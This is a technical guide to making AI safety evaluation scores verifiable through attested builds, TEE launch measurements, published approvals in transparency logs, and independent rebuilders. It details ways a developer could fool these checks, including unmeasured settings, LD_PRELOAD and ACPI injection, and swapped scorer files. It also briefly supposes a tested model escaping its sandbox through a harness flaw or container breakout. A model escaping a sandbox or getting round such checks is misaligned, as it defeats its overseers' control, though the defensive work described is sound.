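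The prototype doesn't solve the secrecy problem either, since the verifier needs the source. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide their inputs, so a different design could keep a scorer secret, but Ron and Monperrus didn't need this feature and didn't test it. Their proof also stops at assembly code and doesn't cover the later steps that produce a finished program or container image. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for whole builds and long audits because their overhead grows with the amount of computation, while a TEE slows the same work by a roughly constant factor.

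Attested builds are therefore the most practical choice today for secret scorers and for images that resist rebuilding.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What the developer must disclose | What verification costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | The verifier's own build tools | Source code, dependencies and build instructions | A complete build, after the developer has made the build reproducible |
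| Attested build | The chip maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, and the build software in the TEE | Digests of the inputs and outputs; the source can stay secret | One signature check and a few digest comparisons, plus one rebuild of the build tool's image per release |
| Zero-knowledge compilation | The proof system, the software that implements it, and the agreed compiler | Source code, compiler and output in the current prototype | About 50 seconds for each small C file |

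## How an image becomes a hardware measurement

An outsider who has linked image 71be to the reviewed commit 3fa8 won't find 71be in the launch measurement. In the 200-task example, the measurement for the original harness begins with 9c41, and hashing the container image alone won't produce that value.

In AWS's worked example, the container's image ID begins with 1e2a520c and is a SHA-256 digest of 64 hexadecimal digits. AWS's tool converts the container into an image for a Nitro Enclave, whose main measurement begins with fac540c3 and is a SHA-384 digest of 96 hexadecimal digits. The two digests have different inputs as well as different hash functions. The image ID is the hash of a short configuration file. A container has no operating-system kernel, so the tool adds one, along with the programs that start the enclave, and measures everything together. A confidential virtual machine also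 has firmware, which runs before the kernel and prepares the virtual hardware. On some platforms, the number of processors also affects the measurement.

### The extension rule

A measurement register is a small store that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend it with the digest of another component:

```
new = H(old || component digest)
```

H is the hash function, which is SHA-384 on the three platforms described here, and `||` joins two values end to end. In the simplest case the register starts at zero, and a virtual machine fills it like this:

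```
M0 = 000...0
M1 = H(M0 || H(firmware))
M2 = H(M1 || H(kernel))
M3 = H(M2 || H(kernel command line))
M4 = H(M3 || H(initial file system))
```

The kernel command line is a line of text with the kernel's startup settings. The initial file system is a small set of files that the kernel unpacks into memory and uses to find the main disk.

The main disk holds the system image, which contains the operating system and perhaps the harness. The image can be many gigabytes, so hashing all of it at every start would be slow. Instead, the builder computes a Merkle tree over the disk's blocks and puts the top digest on the kernel command line. Linux's dm-verity feature checks each block against the tree when a program reads it and rejects any altered block.

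If the developer edits the timeout rule, at least one disk block changes, and so does the top digest on the command line. M1 and M2 stay the same, but M3 and M4 change, and the final measurement goes from 9c41 to e07b.

The order of the steps matters, because extending a register with A and then B gives a different value from B and then A. Later software can't undo an earlier step, since it would have to find an input that hashes to the value it wants. Each component therefore has to measure the next one before starting it. The hardware itself measures only the first component. Malicious firmware could record the digest of an approved kernel and start a different one, so the verifier needs to know the firmware before relying on its measurements.

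The final value doesn't show which component changed, so many systems also keep an event log, which lists the digests in the order they entered the register. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the signed register value, so an attacker can't edit the log without causing a mismatch.

### Where each platform puts the result

AMD and Intel use variations of this rule and divide the components differently. Both support direct boot, in which the host passes the kernel to the firmware without a bootloader.

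| Platform | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | MEASUREMENT | Firmware and the initial state of each virtual processor; with direct boot, also the kernel, command line and initial file system |
| | HOST_DATA | A value that the host chooses at launch |
| Intel TDX | MRTD | Firmware |
| | RTMR0 | Firmware settings, memory layout and tables describing the hardware |
| | RTMR1 | The kernel with direct boot, otherwise the bootloader |
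| | RTMR2 | Command line and initial file system; with a bootloader, also the kernel |
| | RTMR3 | Whatever the software inside adds |
| | MR_CONFIG_ID | A value that the host chooses at launch |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | PCR0 | The whole enclave image |
| | PCR1, PCR2 | The kernel and startup programs; the application |
| | PCR3, PCR4 | The AWS role and the identifier of the machine that started the enclave |
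| | PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image, if there is one |

SEV-SNP has no separate register for the kernel, so direct boot needs an extra step. Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, a cloud provider's help page, explains that the host program QEMU hashes the kernel image and writes the hash into a reserved part of the firmware's memory. AMD's secure processor then measures the firmware, including that hash. The firmware must later check that the kernel it received matches the hash.

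A machine that starts from its own disk can skip this step. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, MEASUREMENT on the company's SEV-SNP machines covers the firmware, the structure of a few special memory pages and the processors' initial state. It doesn't cover the kernel, whose measurements go into a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers. Software, rather than AMD's hardware, attests to those measurements. Editing the harness on such a machine wouldn't change MEASUREMENT.

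Intel's launch register, MRTD, is finalized before the virtual machine runs. enclaive's *Attestation Report* describes how the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, adds the first memory pages and then finalizes the register. The four runtime registers start at zero, and software can extend them later. Since version 6.16 of the Linux kernel, programs can extend a chosen register simply by writing a 48-byte digest to a special file.

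On Nitro, Amazon's own hypervisor produces and signs the report, so the verifier has to trust Amazon instead of a chip maker.

### Computing the value in advance

For Nitro, the command that builds an enclave image also prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2. The other two platforms need a separate tool, because their values also depend on the machine's settings. virtee's *sev-snp-measure* calculates the SEV-SNP measurement from copies of the same files:

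```sh
sev-snp-measure --mode snp --vcpus 8 --vcpu-type EPYC-Genoa \
  --ovmf firmware.fd --kernel harness-kernel --initrd harness-initrd \
  --append "<command line with the disk's top digest>"
```

The calculation doesn't need an AMD processor, so an outsider can run it on a laptop. The cloud provider Verda publishes a script that does this calculation and compares the result with the measurement in a machine's report.

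The firmware must not save its own settings between boots. When reviewing QEMU's instructions for these calculations, Berrangé asked for a warning that measuring a guest isn't secure if its firmware does this.

virtee's *tdx-measure* does the same job for Intel. It needs the ACPI tables, which describe the virtual hardware to the operating system. The tool can generate them for direct boot on one version of Ubuntu. Otherwise, the user copies them from a running machine with the same configuration. An outsider who gets that copy from the developer is letting the developer supply part of the reference value. The tool can translate the tables into readable text, so a careful outsider could at least inspect them.

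### Settings read after the measurement

A correct measurement can still miss inputs that change what the machine does. WhatsApp's system for AI features such as message summaries had this problem before launch. It runs on SEV-SNP machines so that even Meta, WhatsApp's owner, can't read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp’s Private Inference* (April 2026) describes an audit that found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. The full audit report is *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025).

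The host gave each virtual machine a disk with configuration files, and no measurement covered that disk. One file set environment variables for a program that ran at startup. On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load a chosen library before its own libraries. A Meta employee with access to the host could put a malicious library on the disk, disguise it as a JSON file, and name it in `LD_PRELOAD`. The library would then run with full privileges. The attestation report would still be valid, because the approved image had started correctly and loaded the library afterwards.

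The ACPI tables gave the host another way into the virtual machine, because they can contain small programs that the kernel runs during startup. The auditors wrote a table that put a test value at a chosen memory address, then found the value there from inside the virtual machine. A hostile host could have used the same method to read messages or keys. The SEV-SNP measurement didn't include these tables. Intel TDX records them in RTMR0, so a verifier who checked that register would have noticed the change.

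These are the eight high-severity findings:

| Problem | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables came from an unmeasured disk | Run code inside the virtual machine | Accept only a fixed set of variables, with short values and few permitted characters |
| The measurement left out the ACPI tables | Read and change the machine's memory | Use a new bootloader that checks the tables against a measured digest |
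| Reports contained no random number from the client | Reuse an old report indefinitely | Include the client's random number in each report |
| Clients believed the firmware's own claim about its security updates | Pass off vulnerable firmware as up to date | Check the claim against AMD's certificate |
| Reports weren't limited to Meta's machines | Use keys stolen from another AMD processor | Publish the identities of Meta's processors (partial fix) |
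| Outsiders couldn't rebuild the images | Hide a backdoor in a program | Automate the builds and record their inputs (partial fix) |
| Clients accepted images from unmonitored test logs | Run an image that nobody had inspected | Accept only trusted logs |
| Nothing checked the graphics processors' own reports | Use a graphics processor without protection | Check those reports before starting the main program |

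Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly resolved four. The remaining eight were of low severity or informational.

An evaluation needs stricter handling of environment variables than Meta's fix provides. Meta wanted to prevent code from loading, and restricting the variables' names and characters does that. But a time limit of 60 seconds would satisfy those restrictions and could still change a safety score. Inspect's limit on command output also comes from an environment variable, and any value for it would be allowed. The harness should read such settings from the measured image, or hash them and include the digest in its signed results.

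One unresolved low-severity issue could also affect evaluations. Meta's digest for a folder of private files covered the files' contents in alphabetical order of their names, but not the names. Suppose an auditor approves a folder with lenient scoring rules in `draft.json`, which the harness ignores, and strict ones in `settings.json`. The developer could rename the lenient file `settings.json` and the strict one `unused.json`. The contents would stay in the same order, so the digest wouldn't change, but the harness would use the lenient rules. Hess and colleagues recommend packing the folder into an archive that keeps the names, and hashing the archive.

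### Three ways to tie the harness to the report

**Building the harness into the measured system image** is the simplest design to check. The builder unpacks the container's files onto the main disk, and the digest on the command line covers them. Arko and Asad build Kettle into its virtual machine image the same way. The conversion from container to disk image must also be reproducible, or rebuilding 71be is wasted work. Every harness release also changes the launch measurement, even if it alters only one line of the scorer.

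**A measured policy** avoids that. In Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers in confidential virtual machines, a policy file lists the digests of the permitted images. The host puts the policy's hash in HOST_DATA or MR_CONFIG_ID when it launches the machine. A program inside hashes the policy it receives, compares the result with that field, and starts only the containers that the policy permits. Imamura lists three comparisons for the verifier:

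1. The launch measurement must match a known version of the container software and policy program.
2. The field set by the host must match the hash of the expected policy.
3. The image digest in that policy must match the expected one, here 71be.

The second check is easy to forget, but the developer controls the host and could supply a policy that permits any image. The launch measurement would stay the same, and only the policy's hash would differ. An auditor should also check that the policy fixes the container's start command and environment variables, since those can change the score without changing 71be.

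**Loading the harness later** is the most flexible design. A small loader in the measured image fetches the container, hashes it, and records the digest before starting it. On TDX the loader can use RTMR3, which nothing else needs to touch:

```
RTMR3 = SHA-384(000...0 || SHA-384(image digest))
```

Google's Confidential Space, a service for running containers on protected machines, records the container and its settings in register 13 of the virtual TPM, according to Google Cloud.

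SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, but the loader can put the image's digest in the attestation report's free 64-byte field. That field also has to cover the results and a random number from the verifier. As in a Kettle build, one document can hold all three, and the field then holds only the document's digest.

The free field gives weaker protection than a register because software fills it in for every report. An attacker who takes over the machine during the run can request a new report with a false harness digest. The same attacker could add entries to RTMR3 but couldn't remove the original one. A virtual TPM can give SEV-SNP similar registers. Imamura notes that the virtual TPM can run at a privilege level isolated from the guest's operating system, and virtee's tool can calculate the measurement of a machine that includes such a layer.

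If a harness rarely changes, building it into the image is probably best, because the verifier has only one value to compare and the machine doesn't load any code later. Containers for individual tasks usually need one of the other designs.

### Task containers in agent evaluations

An agent evaluation may start a different container for each task. If the 200-task evaluation runs 20 containers at a time, the next one starts whenever an earlier one finishes, so the starting order changes from run to run. Recording each image in RTMR3 would give a different final value every time. Ten images could start in 3,628,800 orders, so nobody could publish every possible value beforehand. Fraunhofer's *measured boot tools* have the same limitation. They can calculate an expected log of the programs a system runs, but the order on a real system may differ.

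The verifier can use the event log instead. It first confirms that the log reproduces the register's value, then looks up each entry in a list of approved images, so the order of the entries no longer matters. Alternatively, the harness can sort the 200 image digests into one list, record the list's digest before the first task, and start only images on that list. The register then has the same value in every run.

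The list should pair each task with its image. If it contained only the digests, the developer could change an unmeasured settings file so that task 57 ran in task 12's image, which is also on the list but might lack the tools that a harmful request needs. The developer should also build all the images before the evaluation, because an image built during the run would probably have a new digest each time.

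In agent evaluations, the tested model chooses the commands that run in these containers. The containers normally share a kernel with the harness, and a command might exploit a flaw to break out. Hess and colleagues reviewed a proposed Meta design in which a program inside the virtual machine would add container measurements to the attestation reports. They warned that a container that broke out could generate reports with false measurements and hide the breakout. They recommended checking each image before loading it, blocking network requests from containers, and rejecting old versions with known flaws.

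Running the task containers in a second confidential virtual machine would protect the harness better. A command that broke out of its container would then control only that machine, while the scorer and the signed results would stay in the first. The harness would have to check the second machine's report before sending it any tasks, and outsiders would need reference values for both machines.

### How reference values multiply

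Suppose an auditor approves 6 releases of the harness for 2 platforms, SEV-SNP and TDX. Each platform has 3 accepted firmware versions, and the developer may use 2, 4, 8 or 16 virtual processors. If every setting affects the result, there are

```
6 releases × 2 platforms × 3 firmware versions × 4 processor counts = 144
```

combinations of expected values. The real number depends on the platform and on how the harness gets into the machine. This table assumes direct boot with the harness built into the system image:

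| Setting | SEV-SNP | TDX | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness release | Changes MEASUREMENT | Changes RTMR2 | Changes PCR0 |
| Firmware version | Changes MEASUREMENT | Changes MRTD and possibly RTMR0 | Not a setting for the user |
| Number of processors | Changes MEASUREMENT | Changes RTMR0 | No effect |
| Memory size | No effect | Changes RTMR0 | No effect |

SEV-SNP puts everything in one field, so the auditor needs all 72 values for that platform (6 × 3 × 4). TDX also has 72 combinations, but the auditor can list the values for each register separately. If all the releases use the same kernel, the auditor needs up to 22 values for TDX: 3 for MRTD, up to 12 for RTMR0, 1 for RTMR1, and 6 for RTMR2. The auditor then needs up to 94 values for the two platforms together.

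With a measured policy, the launch values no longer depend on the harness release. SEV-SNP needs 12 values and TDX needs up to 17. The 6 policy hashes, which both platforms can share if they use the same hash function, bring the total to up to 35. Nitro would need only 6 PCR0 values for the same releases, because AWS's tool calculates them before the user chooses the number of processors or amount of memory.

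Other settings can increase these numbers. With QEMU, the initial state of each SEV-SNP processor includes the processor model presented to the virtual machine, so allowing two models would double the 72 values. The measurement also includes a list of enabled processor features. virtee reports that Linux 6.6 added features and enabled some by default, which changed the usual value from 0x1 to 0x21. Upgrading a host's kernel could therefore produce an unexpected measurement even if the harness is unchanged. On TDX, memory size may affect more than RTMR0. virtee's tool assumes more than 2.75 GB of memory when it calculates only RTMR1 and RTMR2, which suggests that those values could also differ on a smaller machine.

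An evaluation doesn't need this much choice. If the auditor required 8 processors and one firmware version per platform, the 144 combinations would fall to 12.

### Cloud firmware that customers can't rebuild

The cloud provider usually chooses the firmware on a rented machine. *The verification spectrum*, a guide to confidential computing, says that AWS publishes the source code of its SEV-SNP firmware and that anyone can rebuild it with Nix. Google and Microsoft don't offer reproducible builds of theirs. Even on AWS, a closed-source tool modifies the operating-system image before launch. Most customers therefore rely on the provider's signed statement that a firmware measurement is genuine.

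Firmware can also change without the customer doing anything. Google Cloud starts every new virtual machine with its latest firmware. To prevent updates from disrupting customers' checks, the company leaves the firmware's code out of register 0 of the virtual TPM, where a measurement of it would normally go. MEASUREMENT and MRTD do cover the firmware, so an update can change them. The auditor would then have to add the new value to the list or reject every later run.

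An outsider also can't get the right value by starting the same image on another machine. The forum post *How do I validate an attestation's measurement against a bare metal machine* describes running one TDX image on a private server and on Google Cloud. All the values differed except the vendor's identifier and the empty fields. This is only one user's report, but different firmware and virtual hardware would be enough to explain the differences.

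An outsider can sometimes calculate the SEV-SNP measurement without the provider's current firmware file. The calculation normally starts with that file, but virtee's tool can start from its digest instead if the outsider has an older, compatible copy of the firmware. The provider could publish the digest, and the outsider would then add the kernel, the command line and the processor details. This confirms that the harness is the expected one if the firmware works as it should, but it doesn't show what the firmware does.

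Hess and colleagues describe how a small edit to Meta's firmware could have weakened its check of startup files. The firmware was supposed to compare all 32 bytes of each file's hash. An engineer could have shortened the comparison to 4 bytes, and the firmware would have behaved normally in every ordinary test. The engineer would need about 4.3 billion attempts to make a malicious initial file system whose hash had the same first 4 bytes as the genuine one, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. The launch measurement would still match the published one, because it would contain the hash of the genuine file. Meta's developers compiled this firmware by hand at the time, so the edit might have gone unnoticed.

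Whether a provider's signed statement is good enough depends on who is being tested. If a small AI company rents machines from Google, Google has little reason to falsify the firmware to improve that company's score. If Google tests its own Gemini models on Google Cloud, it is both the developer and the firmware supplier. In that case, outsiders should ask for a physical server at another provider, with open-source firmware they can build themselves.

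## How approved images are published and a launch is checked

An outsider who finds 9c41 in an attestation report has to look it up somewhere. A public list of approved images can serve this purpose if each entry connects the measurement to the code that the auditor read and contains enough detail for a sceptic to repeat the work. For release 1.0 of the invented harness, an entry might look like this:

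| Field | Example | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed commit | 3fa8 in `example-lab/harness` | Read the same code as the auditor |
| Build instructions | Dockerfile, exact BuildKit version, archived copies of the base image and packages | Repeat the build |
| Image digest | 71be | Compare it with the rebuilt image |
| Reference values | 9c41 for SEV-SNP and a set of register values for TDX, each with a firmware version and 8 processors | Compare them with the hardware's report |
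| Test inputs | Salted commitments to the 200 requests; digests of the task images and settings | Notice a swapped test |
| Provenance | Digest and location of the signed build record | Check the image's origin without rebuilding |
| Review report | Digest, location and scope | See what the auditor read and what it skipped |
| Validity | 9 November 2026 to 9 May 2027 | Reject runs outside these dates |
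| Status | Approved, unless a later entry withdraws it | Avoid relying on a faulty image |
| Signature | The auditor's | Confirm who approved the image |

The scope needs the most care, because people who see only "approved" will probably assume that the auditor read everything. A useful scope might state that the auditor read the scorer, prompts, Dockerfile and workflow file line by line but didn't examine the Python interpreter or NVIDIA's libraries.

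### Putting the approval in a standard format

Part of this entry fits a format that already exists. A verification summary is an in-toto statement in which a verifier records that it checked an artifact against a policy and whether the artifact passed. SLSA designed it for people who want to rely on a trusted party's decision without collecting all the evidence themselves. It also lets a producer keep the details of its build confidential, which would help with a secret scorer. With short labels in place of the long identifiers, the auditor's summary might be:

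```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "harness", "digest": { "sha256": "71be..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA verification summary v1",
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": { "id": "example-auditor" },
    "timeVerified": "2026-11-09T15:00:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "example-registry/harness",
    "policy": {
      "uri": "harness-review-rules",
      "digest": { "sha256": "88d4..." }
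    },
    "inputAttestations": [
      { "uri": "build-provenance", "digest": { "sha256": "5b0e..." } },
      { "uri": "source-review", "digest": { "sha256": "a917..." } }
    ],
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": ["SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3", "HARNESS_SOURCE_REVIEWED"]
  }
}
```

The `policy` is the set of rules the auditor applied, and `inputAttestations` lists the signed records the auditor used. SLSA permits custom values in `verifiedLevels` if they don't begin with `SLSA_`, so the auditor can add one for a source review.

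The format has no field for reference values or an expiry date. The auditor could add both as extension fields, but SLSA requires programs to ignore fields they don't recognize, so a program that doesn't support the expiry field would accept an expired approval. SLSA's guidelines for its provenance format advise against extensions like this, where ignoring a field turns a rejection into an acceptance. It would be safer to keep in-toto's outer statement and define a new predicate type for harness approvals, because a program that doesn't support the new type can't mistake it for a valid approval. *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), an unfinished internet draft by Google staff, requires an end date in its format for describing how open a system is to inspection.

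### How a transparency log works

A signature doesn't stop the keeper of the list from deleting an awkward entry, or from showing the regulator one list and the public another. A transparency log, a public record that can only grow, makes both detectable. It arranges its entries in a Merkle tree in which each digest covers two below it. For a log of eight entries, in slightly simplified form:

```
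h1 ... h8  =  digests of the eight entries

h12   = H(h1 || h2)        h34   = H(h3 || h4)
h56   = H(h5 || h6)        h78   = H(h7 || h8)
h1234 = H(h12 || h34)      h5678 = H(h56 || h78)

top   = H(h1234 || h5678)
```

The log's operator signs the top digest together with the number of entries. This signed pair is called a checkpoint.

An **inclusion proof** shows that the log contains a given entry. If the harness approval is entry 3, the operator supplies h4, h12 and h5678. The outsider hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4, h12 and h5678 in turn, and compares the result with the top digest in the checkpoint. The proof needs one digest for each layer of the tree, so it needs only 20 for a log with a million entries.

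A **consistency proof** shows that entries have only been added to the log, not changed or removed. Suppose an outsider saved the checkpoint when the log had four entries and its top digest was h1234. The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies h5678. The outsider combines h1234 with h5678, which should give the new top digest. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the result would not match.

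Neither proof stops the operator from keeping two separate logs and showing each to different people. **Witnesses** address this. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* explains that a witness stores the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log and signs a new one only after checking that the two are consistent. Outsiders accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it, and an honest witness will sign checkpoints from at most one of two conflicting histories.

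If outsiders require signatures from three out of ten witnesses, the operator can show one history to three of them and another to three others, even if every witness is honest. Valsorda's remedy is for the people who inspect the log to collect signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any group of eight shares at least one member with any group of three (8 + 3 − 10 = 1).

The witnesses also have to be independent of the operator. Valsorda's example log requires signatures from two of three witnesses, and his own organization, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses. In principle, Geomys could have its own witness and the second sign one history, and its own witness and the third sign another. The log is a small demonstration, but a list of approved images shouldn't count the operator's witness toward the required signatures. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*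 reports that custodians around the world hold 15 dedicated witness devices. One Google team, TrustFabric, operates that network, so the devices provide less independence than 15 separately operated ones would.

### What a log cannot prevent

Witnesses don't read the entries, so someone else has to look at each new one soon after it appears. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check a log's structure but forget to check whether its contents are true, and compares a log with unchecked contents to shop cameras that nobody watches.

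Who can detect a false claim depends on the claim. Transparency.dev describes a firmware log whose entries contain a commit, a set of build tools and the digest of the resulting program, so anyone can repeat the build and expose a false entry. Anyone can also rebuild image 71be to check that it came from commit 3fa8. Only the auditor can tell whether someone has signed an approval with the auditor's stolen key. Another competent person has to read the scorer to find out whether the auditor read it carefully.

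Anyone monitoring the log should download every entry, because a search service can't prove that it returned all the matches. Downloading everything would be easy for a list of harnesses, which might gain a few entries a month.

The log can't stop an auditor from approving a bad scorer or a developer from running an unlisted one. Nobody can remove an entry without breaking the consistency proofs, so if the auditor accidentally logged the text of the 200 dangerous requests, it would stay there permanently. For long or sensitive documents, the auditor should therefore log only a digest, after saving the original. Valsorda points out about his own log that losing the original looks the same as hiding it.

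### Apple, Google and Tinfoil

Three companies already publish records like these for AI services that process private data. Laurie and colleagues' draft has a five-level scale for comparing them. Level 1 requires a digest in a public log that witnesses can check. At level 2, outsiders can also run the program in a test environment. At level 3, they have the complete source code, and at level 4, they can reproduce the build. Level 5 requires a machine-checked mathematical proof.

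Apple's service handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. Apple promises to publish the software image of every release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if related software updates come out first. It also provides tools for running a slightly modified version on a Mac. But it publishes only part of the source code, so researchers must work mostly from binaries, which puts the service at about level 2. Because of the publication delay, a release can also handle requests for weeks before outsiders can inspect it.

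In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries there too and describes a public ledger of the machines involved. According to Google Cloud, the two companies also built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it, but Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept. For components that could leak user data, attestation must use hardware from at least two independent vendors. An evaluation could copy this rule, so that a flaw in one vendor's chips would not be enough to forge a report.

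Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service that discloses much less. Google publishes digests of the server programs before they handle traffic, but it does not publish the programs themselves. Its servers check each other against internal reference values.

Google let the security firm NCC Group inspect the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the review, which took 100 person-days and excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform. The reviewers concluded that the design protects users well from rogue employees but that Google as an organization could still access the data. Only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check the running programs. The written procedure for auditors didn't explain how to recognize a genuine signing key, so an auditor following it would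 have accepted a malicious one. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether some programs read security settings that the log didn't cover. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence in later releases.

Google's example had a minor weakness in how it identified a set of keys. It joined three fields with spaces and hashed the result, so if a field may contain a space, "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gives the same digest as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". An approved-image entry should avoid this by marking clearly where each field ends.

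The start-up Tinfoil runs AI models in protected hardware. Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) explains that GitHub Actions builds the company's public code and records the expected measurement in Sigstore's log, together with the repository, commit and build tools. A program on the user's side fetches the log entry, compares its measurement with the one the hardware reports, and blocks the connection if they differ. As of the article's last update, in September 2025, Tinfoil was still working on reproducible builds. Users therefore had to trust Sigstore and the compiler, and trust that GitHub had built the published code faithfully.

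| Service | Source code | Binaries | Digests | Who can check | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Partly | Yes, within 90 days | Yes | Anyone able to analyse binaries | 2 |
| Google, at the 2025 review | No | No | Yes | Google and auditors it admits | At most 1 |
| Tinfoil, in September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone, if they trust GitHub's build | 3 |

Tinfoil's arrangement is the closest to what an evaluation needs, because it links the measurement to readable code. But in all three systems, the operator or a build service working for it vouches for the software, and no outside reviewer has to sign a release before a client accepts it. An AI developer that adopted Tinfoil's arrangement unchanged could log the edited scorer and still pass every automatic check.

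An evaluation is easier in one respect, because the reader of a published score can check it weeks later and discard it if something is wrong, provided nobody has already acted on it. Apple's devices have to check before they send anything, since nobody can take back leaked data.

### Several rebuilders

Suppose five organizations each rebuild the image on behalf of everyone else, and a reader accepts the link between 3fa8 and 71be if at least three report the same digest. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are compromised is:

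```
P = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95²  +  5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95  +  0.05⁵
  = 0.001128 + 0.000030 + 0.0000003
  ≈ 0.0012
```

That is about 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single rebuilder. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure.

Requiring more agreement makes a false approval harder but also makes it easier to block a genuine one, because a compromised rebuilder can simply report a wrong digest:

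| Required agreement | Chance that attackers can approve a false image | Chance that attackers can block a genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.23 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 0.00003 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.023 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.23 |

Three of five is a reasonable choice if the two errors are equally bad. The list should still show any mismatched results. Even one mismatch means something is wrong, and the auditor should find the cause before anyone relies on the image.

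The calculation depends heavily on the rebuilders being independent. If all five use the same build tool, and there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with it, the total risk rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 0.011, which is almost ten times higher. Adding more rebuilders with the same tool would hardly reduce it. Similarly, if three of the five rent machines from one cloud provider, an attacker who controls that provider has the three votes needed. The rebuilders should therefore use different hosts and, where the build allows it, different copies of the tools built from source.

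The software that checks how many rebuilders agree can also fail. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a similar flaw in Sigstore verification software. Users could require evidence from several logs, but the software counted log entries instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could supply all the evidence. For the same reason, a program that counts rebuilders should count separate organizations instead of signatures.

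### Checking the 74% from start to finish

Suppose a regulator sends the developer a random number when it orders the 200-task evaluation. The developer runs the approved harness on an SEV-SNP machine. The harness writes a results file and puts that file's digest in the first half of the report's 64-byte field and the random number in the second. The developer publishes the file, the report and a score of 74%. An outsider can then make these checks:

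1. **Report signature.** The signature must lead back to AMD's certificate authority, and the processor's certified firmware version must have no known serious flaw. If this fails, somebody may have forged the report, and the score has no hardware evidence behind it.
2. **Freshness.** The second half of the data field must contain the regulator's number. Otherwise the report belongs to a different run, perhaps an old one.
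3. **Measurement.** The report must contain 9c41, the reference value for this platform and these settings. The edited harness, with e07b, would fail here. So would the approved harness on a machine with 16 processors, so a failure isn't proof of cheating. The developer can answer an innocent mismatch by repeating the run with the listed settings.
4. **Approved entry.** The auditor's signature must be valid, the log must contain the entry, and enough witnesses must have signed a recent checkpoint. The run must fall within the entry's dates, with no later entry withdrawing the approval. An invalid signature suggests a forged entry. A missing inclusion proof means that the developer may have an approval that nobody else can see. An old checkpoint could conceal a withdrawal.
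5. **Reviewed commit.** At least three rebuilders must report that commit 3fa8 produces image 71be, and that 71be with the listed firmware and settings gives 9c41. If they don't, the code that the auditor read may not be the code that ran. A missing package or an unstable build could also be the cause. Signed provenance may then be enough for an outsider who trusts the build platform.
6. **Score.** The digest of the results file must match the first half of the data field, and the input digests in the file must match the entry. The outsider then recomputes the score from the recorded outcomes: 148 refusals out of 200 is 74%. A wrong file digest means that the file is not the one the harness produced. A wrong input digest means that the developer ran a different test, such as one with 40 easier requests. If only the percentage is wrong, the developer has misreported a genuine result.

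A failed check leaves the score unverified but doesn't show that it's false. The checking program should report which step failed and stop there.

Google's tools show how such programs can go wrong. Anderson and colleagues found that a command-line tool for checking approvals repeated any text the user gave it, so an attacker could make it print that a fake program was valid. The tool still reported success to any script that had called it. Google said it had since fixed this. Google had also switched off the check for inclusion in the public log in its example for auditors, apparently because auditors were supposed to do it by hand. A program for the 200-task evaluation should treat a skipped check as a failed one.

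People who read the score also need to know when the run took place. The regulator can publish the random number with its issue date, which shows that the run didn't happen before then. If the developer logs the digest of the results file on the day the run finishes, the log's witnesses provide evidence that the run happened no later than that day.

### Urgent patches

Suppose someone discovers that a model can use a flaw in the harness to escape from its sandbox. The developer fixes it in an hour, but the patched harness has a new commit, image digest and measurement, and the auditor may need weeks for a full review. Apple's 90-day allowance permits such a delay because a phone service can't stop while researchers examine a security fix. An evaluation usually can stop, so in most cases it is best to postpone the run.

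If the result can't wait, the auditor could issue a provisional entry. It would cover only the changes since 3fa8 and expire after perhaps two weeks, and any score that depended on it would also be labeled provisional. A ten-line change is quick to read, and the rebuilders can confirm that nothing else in the source changed. A new library version is harder to review, since a one-line change to `requirements.txt` can bring in thousands of lines of unread code.

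AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* suggests checking who signed an image instead of what it contains when a service's code changes often. On Nitro, the register PCR8 identifies the signing certificate and stays the same from one release to the next. But if the developer holds the signing key, the edited scorer would pass a check of PCR8. Even if the auditor holds the key, a verifier that checks only PCR8 would keep accepting a faulty image after it has been withdrawn.

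### Withdrawing a faulty image

The auditor can't delete an entry from the log, so it withdraws an image by adding another entry. The inclusion proof for the original approval remains valid, so a dishonest developer can keep presenting it. Valsorda notes the same limitation in his own system, where the proof shows that a key is in the log but not that it's the person's newest key. A design for efficiently proving that an entry is the newest was due by the end of 2026. Until such tools are common, a checking program can download the whole list of approved images and look for withdrawals.

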